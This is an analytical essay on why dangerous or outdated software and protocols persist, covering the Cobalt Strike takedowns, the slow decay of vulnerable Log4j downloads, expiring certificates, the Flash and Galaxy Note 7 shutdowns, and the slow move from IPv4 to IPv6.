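### The campaign against Cobalt Strike

The best evidence that sustained removal can work comes from Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate attacks. One part runs on the machine the tester has broken into, and the other is a server that sends it commands. Its maker, Fortra, vets customers before selling to them, but criminals have long used cracked copies of older versions, often to prepare ransomware attacks.

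In March 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, obtained a US court order against the infrastructure behind these copies. They relied partly on copyright, since the cracked versions contained Fortra's and Microsoft's code. They then searched the internet for servers running cracked copies and asked hosting companies to shut them down. In June 2024 an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave hosts in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86 per cent) were offline.

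Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. It said the average time between detecting a copy and taking it down had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. The announcement did not give the underlying counts or the counting method. Scans can detect only copies running on servers they recognise, so the figure leaves out copies stored on private disks or running on well-hidden servers.

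Faster takedowns alone could also produce much of the fall. The average number of servers online at once equals the number set up each week multiplied by how many weeks each one lasts. If criminals set up 100 a week and each lasts five weeks, a scan will find about 500. If each lasts one week, it will find about 100, an 80 per cent fall, even though criminals set up as many as before. Fortra's percentage doesn't show how much of the fall came from faster takedowns. Criminals would still be worse off, because losing a server after a week can interrupt an attack, and replacing it takes time.

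Attackers also had other tools. Microsoft reported in August 2022, before the court order, that criminal and state-backed groups were adopting Sliver, a free program with similar functions. Others used cracked copies of a commercial rival, Brute Ratel, or the free program Havoc. In 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks found attackers using another free tool, AdaptixC2. Cobalt Strike was still the most common tool of its kind in the security company Recorded Future's scans for 2024. The campaign made Cobalt Strike less reliable for criminals, but Fortra's figure cannot show that it reduced the number of attacks.

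The action against Cobalt Strike also depended on conditions that many dangerous programs don't meet. Cobalt Strike has an owner, Fortra, with a copyright claim and the money to pursue it for years, and its users need a server that outsiders can find. A password-guessing program that runs on one offline computer has no such server for investigators to find.

### Casual and determined users

People who call takedowns futile can point to those that followed the release of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. A notice dated 24 November 2026 from its publisher, Take-Two, led GitHub to act against 3,007 repositories connected with an unofficial attempt to run the game on PCs, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). Eight days later, 松本 (2026) reported in *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* that GitHub had disabled two more repositories and about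 6,100 forks. Some of these may have existed before the first notice, but a larger second number would be expected if people were copying repositories faster than GitHub was removing them.

Another GitHub takedown that month had more effect on its target. Wand-Enhancer unlocked the paid features of Wand, an app for cheating in single-player games. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes how a notice naming four files led GitHub to process a takedown against a network of 102,000 repositories. The network was so large because users followed instructions to build the program in their own forks. The developer deleted the four files and then retired the project. About 1,100 forks were online afterwards, and those Van der Sar checked appeared to date from after the clean-up. The makers of Wand had also targeted an earlier unlocking tool and 47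 forks in 2024, but that removal had not ended demand for such tools.

Courts can make copies harder to find across many sites at once. Hughes, a legal scholar, describes orders in dozens of jurisdictions that require internet providers to block pirate websites. A growing number let copyright owners add new addresses with little further procedure. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines such blocks in Britain. Blocking one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, mostly sent its users to other pirate sites or to tools to bypass the block. Blocking many sites together reduced piracy and increased the use of legal services.

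Many people evidently give up when a search takes too long. The fall in Tornado Cash deposits suggests the same, although fear of prosecution must have contributed. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers has a strong reason to keep looking and no legal substitute, unlike someone who can rent a film they cannot find for free.

The value of a takedown depends largely on who causes the harm. With a program like DeepNude, each casual user can create new victims, so making it hard to find could prevent many cases even if determined users keep their copies. With a program that could shut down a power grid, one skilled group with one copy is enough to cause the harm, and that group is the least likely to be deterred by a missing download page. A takedown may still delay an attack, but this helps only if the grid's operators use the time to fix the flaw the program exploits.

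## How updates, expiry dates and remote switches reach software in use

Defenders can use the time a takedown gives them only if they can get a fix to the machines at risk. Some software has a channel for this. A phone contacts its maker for new versions, a browser stops accepting a website's certificate after a set date, and a few programs contain an instruction to stop working. Makers can use these channels to change or disable copies that other people already own, which is the closest downloaded software comes to a recall. Plenty of software has no such channel, so its users have to find out about a fault and repair it themselves.

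### Log4Shell, a fix with no delivery

Log4j is a free library that Java programmers use to keep a log, a running record of what a program does. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it, disclosed a flaw that became known as Log4Shell. An attacker only had to get a program to log a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a login box. Log4j would then fetch code from an address in that line and run it. Sonatype's *Log4Shell by the Numbers* reports that the fixed version reached Maven Central, the main registry of Java packages, on 10 December. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw nearly a million times within 72 hours of the disclosure, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

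Maven Central cannot send the Log4j fix to anyone. It supplies whichever version a programmer's tools request, including the old ones. Sonatype, which runs it, can therefore count how many people still request them. Some projects switched within a day or two, but 41 per cent of the copies downloaded between 4 February and 10 March 2022 predated the fix, according to SoS-VO's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*. The share was 13 per cent in 2024 and about the same in 2025. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counts roughly 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million in 2025, four years after the fix.

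Most of these downloads result from choices somebody made long ago. A programmer who builds on Log4j usually pins it, naming one exact version in the project's build file so the build tools always fetch that version. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) found that 99.21 per cent of dependency entries on Maven Central name a single version instead of a range. Pinning stops a new release from breaking a working program, but it also keeps out fixes. Programmers then copy the build file, with the old version number in it, into their next project.

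Many developers got Log4j indirectly, through another package, as happened with left-pad, and they generally wait for that package's developers to update first. Fifteen months after the disclosure, programmers were still publishing new library versions that relied on vulnerable Log4j, and 94 per cent of those versions included it through another library. Other copies have nobody left to update them, because the company that made the camera or office phone system has closed or no longer supports that model.

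### Decay towards a floor

The vulnerable share of downloads fell fast, then slowly, and then seems to have stopped falling. A simple formula for this pattern is

*s*(*t*) = *f* + (*s*₀ − *f*)e^(−*kt*)

Here *s*(*t*) is the vulnerable share at time *t*, *s*₀ is the share at the start, and *k* sets how quickly people update. The floor, *f*, is the share that nobody updates in the period measured.

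From 41 per cent in early 2022, the vulnerable share could fall by 28 percentage points before reaching its floor of 13 per cent. For the share to be within a point of that floor by mid-2024, the gap must have halved about every six months or faster. If it halved exactly every six months, the vulnerable share would have been 27 per cent after half a year, 20 per cent after one year and just under 15 per cent after two.

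The lack of progress between 2024 and 2025 supports including a floor. If the share had kept shrinking at the steady proportional rate that took it from 41 per cent to 13 per cent by mid-2024, it would have reached about 8 per cent a year later. But three measurements can't establish the shape of a curve, and the floor probably falls too as companies shut down old systems. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *CSRB Review*, expected unpatched copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer".

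Data on libraries show the same slowing. Among libraries that had relied on vulnerable Log4j, the share whose newest version still relied on it fell to 65 per cent in three months but took 308 days to reach 50 per cent. If the early rate had continued, the share would have been about 23 per cent by then. Log4Shell was famous, and fixes for less famous flaws often spread less well. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* found that only 9 per cent of the Java flaws it examined had disappeared from the newest version of every affected library.

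Sonatype's percentages are shares of downloads, though people often read them as shares of installed copies. SC Media, for example, reported the 2024 figure as 13 per cent of "active Log4j installations". A company's build server may download the same old file hundreds of times a week, while a program that somebody installed in 2020 and never rebuilt downloads nothing. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a Sonatype speaker compared the method to monitoring COVID through waste water. The comparison is about right, because the method shows whether the problem is growing or shrinking but not who has it.

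The security company Tenable scanned installed systems and got a much lower number. On average, the vulnerable share of an organisation's systems fell from 10 per cent in December 2021 to 2.5 per cent in October 2022, according to an article reposted by The Cyber Post. The flaw later returned in about one in three of the fixed systems. Staff may have restored an old backup or installed another product that contained Log4j.

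Finding the copies of Log4j was much of the work. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that many companies could not quickly identify where they had vulnerable code, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*. That is about eighteen years of full-time work for one person. Attackers kept looking for the remaining copies. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites internet traffic measurements that recorded attempts to exploit Log4Shell from 2021 to 2025.

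### WannaCry and the patch people had not installed

Microsoft has delivered Windows patches through an update channel for decades, but a serious flaw can still do great damage when owners delay installing them. The US National Security Agency had developed an attack program, EternalBlue, that took control of Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and nobody could recall it after that.

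On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and encrypted their files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, and Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available. Hospitals had reasons to wait. An update can break the software that runs a scanner, and the scanner's manufacturer may not allow customers to update it.

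WannaCry contained an accidental off switch. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day of the outbreak, which halted most new infections. This did not affect EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used to spread, and six weeks later another destructive program, NotPetya, used it against computers that were still unpatched.

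### What automatic updates need, and what they can spread

With automatic updates, the owner doesn't have to read about a flaw and look for the patch. The program contacts its maker's server at intervals, downloads any new version, checks the maker's digital signature and installs it. This requires a working connection, a maker that still produces updates, a device that can run them, and an owner who consents or at least leaves the feature switched on. Companies often switch it off to test each update first.

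On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers with its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks. Falcon tried to read data that wasn't there, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction through the same update channel. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time.

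Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon received the file, because CrowdStrike treated it as data rather than as a new version. The company now sends such files to a small group of computers first and lets customers decide when to accept them. Staged delivery limits the damage from a mistake, but it leaves the remaining computers unprotected for longer when the update is an urgent fix.

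An attacker who gets into a maker's systems can use the same update channel. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing corporate networks, before the company signed and released it. Because the signature was genuine, the software passed customers' checks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the affected versions between March and December, while those who had fallen behind on their updates did not receive the backdoor. The intruders exploited only a small share of the customers who installed it, including nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

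Slow updating therefore gives some protection against malicious releases. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), based on tens of thousands of applications, puts the median dependency 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. It also reports that half of organisations had used some library version within a day of its release, and that 1.6 per cent of those using npm had run at least one malicious package during the year. Datadog recommends waiting about a week before installing a new version, which it says could keep out most malicious ones. A week is short compared with a median lag of 278 days, but waiting that long to install the Log4Shell fix would have left vulnerable systems open to attack.

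### Revocation depends on somebody checking

Other channels change what other computers will accept, without changing the software itself. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, which is a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that website. A thief who steals the bank's key can impersonate the site, and nobody can make the thief delete the key. But the authority can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that browsers should stop trusting it.

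A revocation notice protects only people whose browsers check for it. For years, browsers were supposed to download the certificate authority's list of revoked certificates or query the authority about each certificate they encountered. The queries slowed page loading and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. If the authority didn't answer, most browsers accepted the certificate, because otherwise an outage at one authority would have made thousands of websites unreachable.

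To use a stolen key, a thief usually has to control part of the victim's connection, and can therefore also block the browser's revocation check. Adam Langley, then an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Revocation has since become more dependable, mainly because browsers now receive lists of revoked certificates through automatic updates. Chrome gave up most of the older checks in 2012 and now relies on a short list of important revocations, which Google sends out through its own update system. In 2025 Mozilla's Firefox began downloading a compressed list meant to cover nearly all revoked web certificates.

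Somebody has to request that a certificate be revoked. In April 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many web servers. Three weeks later, most of the vulnerable certificates still had not been revoked.

### Shorter lives for web certificates

Expiry needs no message, query or report of a theft, because each certificate carries an end date. After that date, browsers block the page or show a full-screen warning. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are certificate authorities and the makers of browsers and operating systems, sets the rules for web certificates and has decided to rely more heavily on expiry. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, set out a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47, and Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, reported that it had passed.

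The table gives the schedule as DigiCert, a certificate authority, publishes it. The last column is calculated as half the certificate's life, which is the average time left if a thief steals the key on a random day.

| Date of issue | Maximum life | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
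| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

The calculation assumes that the site creates a new key each time it renews. If it keeps the old key, a thief who has that key can also use the new certificate, because certificates are public. Attacks that finish within a day or two will also be little affected. The same ballot reduces how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the web address, from 398 days to 10, so a person who has sold an address will lose the ability to renew its certificate much sooner.

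Expiry works on the web because computers usually have the correct date, browsers enforce expiry dates, and every site has to keep renewing its certificate. This creates work for honest site owners. A site that now renews once or twice a year will need to renew about eight times a year from 2029, and visitors will see a warning page if it misses a renewal. Most owners will have to automate renewal. Certificate authorities also gain some power, because one that refuses to renew a certificate can cut a site off within weeks unless another authority will issue one.

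### When Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired

An expiry date has no effect on old software if the computer does not enforce it, as happened with Secure Boot in 2026. When a PC is switched on, Secure Boot makes the firmware (the software built into the circuit board) check that each startup program carries a signature from a recognised source, so that malware cannot load before Windows. Almost every PC contains certificates that Microsoft issued for this purpose in 2011. Microsoft staff confirmed on the company's forum that the certificates' expiry dates were 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

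Computers kept starting normally after the June Secure Boot certificate expiry. LWN's *Secure Boot certificate expiration is here*, by a Microsoft engineer, explains that the expiry would not stop any machine that could already boot. This is because, under the Secure Boot specification, firmware should check signatures and ignore the dates (Debian Wiki, 2026). Firmware has no reliable source for the date, since anyone with access to the machine can change its only clock, as a programmer posting as kraxel pointed out in *Why?* (2025). If firmware enforced the dates, a dead clock battery could make a healthy computer reject its graphics card's startup code, and the owner would have no display for correcting the time.

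Since the expiry, Microsoft has had to sign new startup programs with its 2023 certificates, and computers that have only the 2011 certificates will reject those programs. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that such computers still get ordinary Windows updates but no new protection for the startup process, including lists of dangerous startup programs to block. After the October date, Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, described machines in this state. In effect, the expiry left the old startup software running but blocked repairs to it, which is close to the opposite of a recall.

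Microsoft could have tried to get rid of the old software by revoking the 2011 certificates. Jason Sandys, a Microsoft employee, wrote on the forum that the company had "no intent" to do so, because it would serve no purpose and would "cause widespread issues". Too many installation disks, recovery tools and working computers depend on programs signed with those certificates. Persistence of use occurs here even though one company issued the certificates and can send revocations to most of the machines.

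Getting the new certificates onto old computers was also slow. Debian's maintainers complain that Microsoft created the replacements in 2023 but began signing other companies' startup software with them only in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate for that purpose expired. A common rule of thumb is to start switching halfway through the old certificate's life, which would have been around the end of 2018. In spring 2026 an administrator with 20,000 fairly new Dell computers wrote on Microsoft's forum that only about 800 had finished updating. Arden White of Microsoft replied that the automatic rollout was deliberately cautious and waited for evidence that each combination of hardware and firmware could take the change safely. That caution seems reasonable after the CrowdStrike outage, particularly for an update that could stop a computer from starting.

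Some machines may never get the new certificates. The update can require new firmware from the computer's manufacturer, and Microsoft (2026) warns that the manufacturer may no longer support the model. Getting the certificates automatically also requires a supported version of Windows. If an organisation has Microsoft manage its computers, they must also be able to send diagnostic data through the organisation's firewall.

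Another set of certificates, for Windows Update itself, expires on 17 May and 19 June 2027, with immediate effect. Windows uses these certificates to confirm that it has reached Microsoft's real update servers. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), computers without the replacements will stop receiving any updates from the service. Owners of supported versions can still download the missing update by hand, but those on unsupported versions will have to upgrade. The machines most likely to miss the deadline are those people already neglect, so the expiry could raise the floor in the decay formula by cutting them off from later fixes.

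### Adobe's cut-off date for Flash

Adobe built an expiry date into Flash Player, a program that ran animations, games and video in web pages and had flaws that attackers had exploited for years. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would end support at the end of 2020. Versions released in the final months contained a date check that blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021, so Adobe did not have to reach anyone's computer that day.

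For ordinary users this worked very well. Websites had had more than three years to move to the video and animation features built into modern browsers, and the browser makers removed Flash at about the same time. Microsoft later sent out an update that deleted its copy from Windows. By then a person who wanted to keep using Flash needed an old player and an old browser.

Some users could still run Flash Player after Adobe's cut-off date. Copies from before Adobe added the date check still worked, and Adobe had left a setting that let companies exempt websites they chose. Adobe also licensed another firm, Harman, to continue supporting business customers, and a separate distributor in China kept publishing its own version. A railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian lost its Flash-based scheduling system on the day of the cut-off, and its technicians restored it by installing an older copy.

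Adobe disabled most copies of its Flash player, but the files people had made for it survived. Volunteers wrote Ruffle, which plays those files without using any of Adobe's code and is probably safer than the original player. The Internet Archive uses Ruffle to keep thousands of old games and animations playable.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung used a remote update to finish a physical recall. Some batteries in its Galaxy Note 7 phone, released in August 2016, overheated and caught fire. Samsung recalled the phones in September, but some of the replacements also caught fire, and it ended production in October. Samsung offered owners a refund or another phone, with extra credit if they chose another Samsung, and US authorities banned the Note 7 from aircraft.

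By early December people had returned more than 93 per cent of the 1.9 million phones recalled in the United States. Samsung then announced an update, starting on 19 December, that would stop the remaining phones from charging. Verizon, one of the largest American networks, at first declined to distribute it, because customers travelling over the holidays might be unable to call for help. It relented the following month. In January 2017 Samsung reported that customers worldwide had returned 96 per cent of the 3.06 million phones sold.

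That is far above the 62 per cent for recalled cars, but the update accounts for little of it. More than nine in ten American owners had already handed in their phones, for money and to avoid a fire. The update could affect only the last 7 per cent, or around 130,000 phones, whose owners had ignored months of warnings. It worked well for those, since a phone that won't charge is soon harmless even if it stays in a drawer. But an owner who kept the phone off the network and refused updates could have kept charging it.

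### Conditions for a remote recall

Samsung could send updates to nearly every Note 7. It also had sole authority over the software, so no other company could issue an update that switched charging back on. Owners could not get another working Note 7 elsewhere, and hardly any of them resisted. Recalls tend to fail where one of these conditions is missing. Secure Boot had a single authority, but many of the computers depended on firmware that their manufacturers no longer updated. Flash users could turn to Adobe's older players and later to Ruffle. Log4j never had a channel for sending updates to installed copies.

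Substitutes can make a recall easier or limit what it achieves. Modern browser features made it easier to retire Flash because they gave websites a safer way to do the same work. But even a successful recall doesn't remove a dangerous capability if an equally dangerous substitute is available, such as the free attack tools that criminals used in place of Cobalt Strike.

Resistance is the hardest condition to meet with software made for attack. A criminal who depends on a program can run it on an offline computer, set the clock back or delete the part that checks for updates. If the source code is public, anyone can do this once and share the result. Browser makers could end the use of SHA-1, an outdated method of signing certificates, because websites needed browsers to accept their certificates, but an attack program works without such acceptance. Updates can still reach the machines it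 would be used against, since most of their owners want the repair. An operator can cut off a hostile user without anyone's cooperation only if the software stays on the operator's servers, as a hosted AI model does.

The same conditions give a company power over honest customers. In July 2009 Amazon learned that a publisher had sold electronic editions of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* without the rights to them. It deleted the books from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the price. One customer, a high-school student, was left with class notes that referred to a missing text, and he sued. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the deletion stupid. Amazon agreed in a settlement not to delete books remotely from Kindles in the United States without the owner's consent, except in cases of refunds, court orders or malicious code.

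## Why a widely used protocol is hard to replace

Replacing a widely used protocol, such as email's, is harder than patching a router because each operator has a reason to wait for the others to switch. A hospital can patch its own router without waiting for anyone else.

### The cost of moving first

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed what happens when the users of an old standard can move to a new one only gradually. Those who move early suffer most from incompatibility, because they spend the longest time with few others using the new standard. This can keep people on the old standard even when they would all be better off on the new one, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". They also describe the opposite danger, in which people rush to a new standard and strand those who stay on the old one.

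A simple model shows how the waiting works. Suppose everyone uses one protocol or the other, and a share *x* of them already use the new one. Being able to reach everybody is worth *b*, so a user of the old protocol gets *b*(1 − *x*) and a user of the new one gets *bx*. The new protocol is also better in itself by *g*, and switching costs *c*. Switching therefore pays when

*bx* + *g* − *c* > *b*(1 − *x*), which is the same as *x* > 1/2 + (*c* − *g*)/(2*b*)

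With *b* = 10, *g* = 2 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 60 per cent. When half the users have moved, staying is worth 5 and switching is worth 3, so the next user waits. When 70 per cent have moved, staying is worth 3 and switching is worth 5, so the remaining users switch without persuasion. Reaching 60 per cent is difficult because each user who switches before then would be better off staying at that moment.

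In this example, though, the users are right to stay, because if they all switched together, each would end up with 8 (10 + 2 − 4), less than the 10 they have now. If *g* were 6, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent and a joint move would leave everyone with 12. Users would then be trapped, unlike in the first case, because the first person to switch alone would still drop from 10 to 2.

### How common is lock-in?

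Economists disagree about how often the trap occurs. The standard example used to be the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented in 1985 as an inferior layout that survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought it. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than its rival, Dvorak. The ergonomic studies they cite found Dvorak only about 2 to 6 per cent faster, a small gain for weeks of retraining.

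Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly, in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), that people use "path dependence" to mean three different things. It can mean only that past choices affect present ones, or that people regret a choice but nobody could have known better when they made it. Only the third meaning involves an error that people could have avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it rests on restrictive and implausible assumptions. In the model's terms, they think *c* is usually larger than *g* when an old standard survives.

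Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition between incompatible networks tends to tip towards a single winner, after which newcomers often find it too hard to enter. People choose the network they expect others to choose, and Farrell and Klemperer note that these expectations often rest on history, such as past market shares, rather than on which network is better.

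The critics seem to be right about the keyboard. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further and treat QWERTY as an efficient design that was a poor model case from the start. But the critics' evidence comes mostly from products that companies sell. A company that owns a new standard can pay early users to adopt it and earn the money back later, whereas nobody owns an open internet protocol. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known elsewhere. The dispute also matters less than it might appear for anyone trying to get rid of a dangerous protocol, because a protocol that people keep for good reasons is just as hard to switch off as one they keep by mistake.

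### IPv6 and the addresses that didn't run out

The longest-running example is the Internet Protocol, which gives every connected machine an address and carries data between them. IPv4, the version in general use since 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw in the early 1990s that this would be too few, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, published a successor called IPv6 in December 1995. Its addresses are four times as long, which provides enough for every device anyone is likely to build.

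IPv6's longer addresses also made it incompatible with IPv4. An IPv4 message has a fixed space for the destination address, and an IPv6 address is too long to fit, so an IPv4-only machine cannot address a message to an IPv6-only machine. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by APNIC, the organisation that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says that engineers looked for a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged but found none that worked.

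IPv6's designers settled on running it alongside IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack. A dual-stack laptop has both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. When it looks up a website, it may get back an address of each kind, and it usually tries the IPv6 one first and falls back to IPv4 if that fails. Everyone was supposed to run both protocols before the IPv4 addresses ran out, and then drop IPv4. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, when well under 1 per cent of Google's users connected to Google over IPv6.

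The internet kept working because of address sharing, or network address translation (NAT). A home router has one public address and gives each device in the house a private one. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, assigns a port number to the connection, and records the private address and port number in a table. The reply comes back to that port number, and the router looks it up and passes the page to the laptop. There are about 65,000 port numbers, so dozens of devices can easily share an address. Many phone and broadband companies now do the same on a larger scale, putting many households behind one address.

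When customers share IPv4 addresses, outside machines can't easily connect to a device behind the router, and the translating equipment is expensive for a large network. But sharing works well enough that most customers never notice. Ibrahim adds in *Schrödinger's IPv6 Cat* that networks can also buy IPv4 addresses from one another, and that sharing and trading together removed the urgency of moving to IPv6. Ibrahim works for the European address registry and wants IPv6 to succeed, so this admission goes against Ibrahim's own interests.

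### Why running both keeps the old one alive

Dual stack solves the first mover's problem in the threshold model. A network that adds IPv6 and keeps IPv4 can still reach everyone, so it doesn't have to wait for 60 per cent of the others to adopt IPv6 first. But dual stack also removes the pressure that would have led late adopters to switch.

In 2019, in initial findings from a study with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech concluded that network effects "play almost no role" in a network operator's decision about moving to IPv6. An operator can realistically stay on IPv4, run both protocols, or run IPv6 internally and translate at the edges. All three give its customers essentially the same internet, so one operator's move to IPv6 puts no pressure on the others. In the formula, *b* drops out and each operator compares *g*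 with *c*.

Keeping a widely used protocol is often cheaper for an operator than replacing it. Operators that deploy IPv6 pay for equipment, training and continuing compatibility with IPv4, while those that stay with IPv4 pay only for extra addresses, and only if they are growing. Data available in 2019 fitted this account. In 169 countries, 79 per cent of the total, IPv6 capability had never risen above 5 per cent. In another 18 it had risen and then stalled, at levels from 8 per cent in Austria to 59 per cent in Belgium. Differences in income per head explained about half of the variation between countries.

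The main point is about who has a reason to act now. It could hold even if, as some readers of the findings objected, operators do watch their competitors and everyone will have to pay for the change eventually. India fits this account despite being a fairly poor country with one of the highest shares in the world, because much of its growth came from Reliance Jio, a new mobile network. For Jio, *g* was large because it needed addresses for hundreds of millions of customers, and *c* was small because it had no old equipment to protect.

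An operator gains from turning IPv4 off only when keeping it costs more than losing contact with the machines that still need it. Suppose reaching the whole internet is worth 10 to an operator and keeping IPv4 running costs it 1. If a share *y* of the machines it cares about can use IPv6, dropping IPv4 loses it 10(1 − *y*), so it will keep IPv4 until *y* passes 90 per cent. If IPv4 costs only 0.2 to run, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. This is why the Internet Governance Project expected no outside pressure on lagging operators until so few IPv4-only networks remained that others might cut them off.

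Running IPv4 and IPv6 together can also hide faults in IPv6. ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026) reports a talk by two engineers from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. One of them, Nick Buraglio, explained that a machine running both protocols falls back to IPv4 when IPv6 is broken, so nobody notices or fixes the fault. ESnet removed IPv4 from two floors of its own offices nearly six years ago. This exposed gaps in software, hardware and documentation, which its staff could then report to the manufacturers.

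An IPv6-only network like that one still needs a translator to reach sites that have only IPv4. So does an option Google began previewing in November 2026 for customers who rent its computers to run large groups of programs. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how big AI installations can use up their private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power. Addresses are scarce again for these customers, which gives them their own reason to move to IPv6. But their translators still need external IPv4 addresses, so IPv4 shrinks to the edges of the network and remains in use there.

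### What half of Google's users means

On 28 March 2026, more than half of Google's users reached it over IPv6 for the first time. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives the figure as 50.10 per cent. The share had reached 49.56 per cent on 21 June 2025, then fell back for months. In late April, APNIC still described it as around half.

Both of those dates were Saturdays. Google's figure rises at weekends because most mobile networks and many home connections have IPv6, but many offices don't. In a 2020 Slashdot post, *IPv6 Adoption Hits 32%*, a reader called Tim the Gecko noticed that the midweek dip had halved once people began working from home. The first Saturday above 50 per cent is therefore a peak, and that week's average was probably lower.

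Google's *Statistics*, the running graph these figures come from, shows the percentage of users who reach Google's services over IPv6, but people often misquote it as a share of traffic. ARIN, for example, wrote in its account of the ESnet talk that about half of global internet traffic uses IPv6. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, a sceptical message to a network operators' mailing list, Bush (2026) countered that IPv6 made up about 10 per cent of traffic at the Seattle exchange, one of the larger places where networks connect to each other. That figure is probably too low for the internet as a whole, because video companies keep copies of popular films inside broadband networks, so much of the heaviest IPv6 traffic never crosses an exchange.

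APNIC measured 42 per cent in April by running small tests inside online advertisements and weighting each country by its estimated number of internet users. APNIC suggests that the true figure lies between its own and Google's. Ford's average of several sources was 43 per cent, with France at 73 per cent and Spain at 10 per cent.

Most internet users in China have IPv6, but most traffic there still goes over the older protocol, IPv4. The government has directed the change to IPv6 for years, and *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of Chinese internet users had active IPv6 by December 2025. By June 2026, IPv6 still carried only 35 per cent of the country's traffic.

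The share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 has grown by roughly three percentage points a year since 2020, when it was 32 per cent. At that pace it would reach 90 per cent around 2039, some 44 years after the IETF published the protocol. Growth could slow if offices and old equipment take longer to switch than phones did, or speed up if a large service stops supporting IPv4.

### How networks harden around a protocol

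Even a change that a protocol explicitly allows can fail. Traffic between a browser and a website usually passes through other machines, such as a company's firewall or a school's filter, which engineers call middleboxes. Their makers design them to recognise traffic as it looks at the time. If a field has held the same value for fifteen years, a middlebox may treat any other value as an attack or an error and drop the connection. Because of this problem, which engineers call ossification, the two ends of a connection can agree on a change and still be unable to use it.

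The clearest example is TLS, the protocol that encrypts web pages. At the start of a connection, a browser sends the number of the newest TLS version it supports. A server that supports only an older version is supposed to reply with that version's number. When engineers tested version 1.3 during its design, a few per cent of servers dropped the connection instead. The rule for choosing a version was two decades old, but many programmers had never checked that their servers followed it.

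The designers got round this by having browsers that use TLS 1.3 put the number for 1.2 in the usual field and list the versions they really support in an optional part of the message, which older servers ignore. Middleboxes were the next obstacle. When Google switched on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, a common brand of corporate filter cut the connections and thousands of laptops in Maryland schools lost network access, so Google turned the draft off again.

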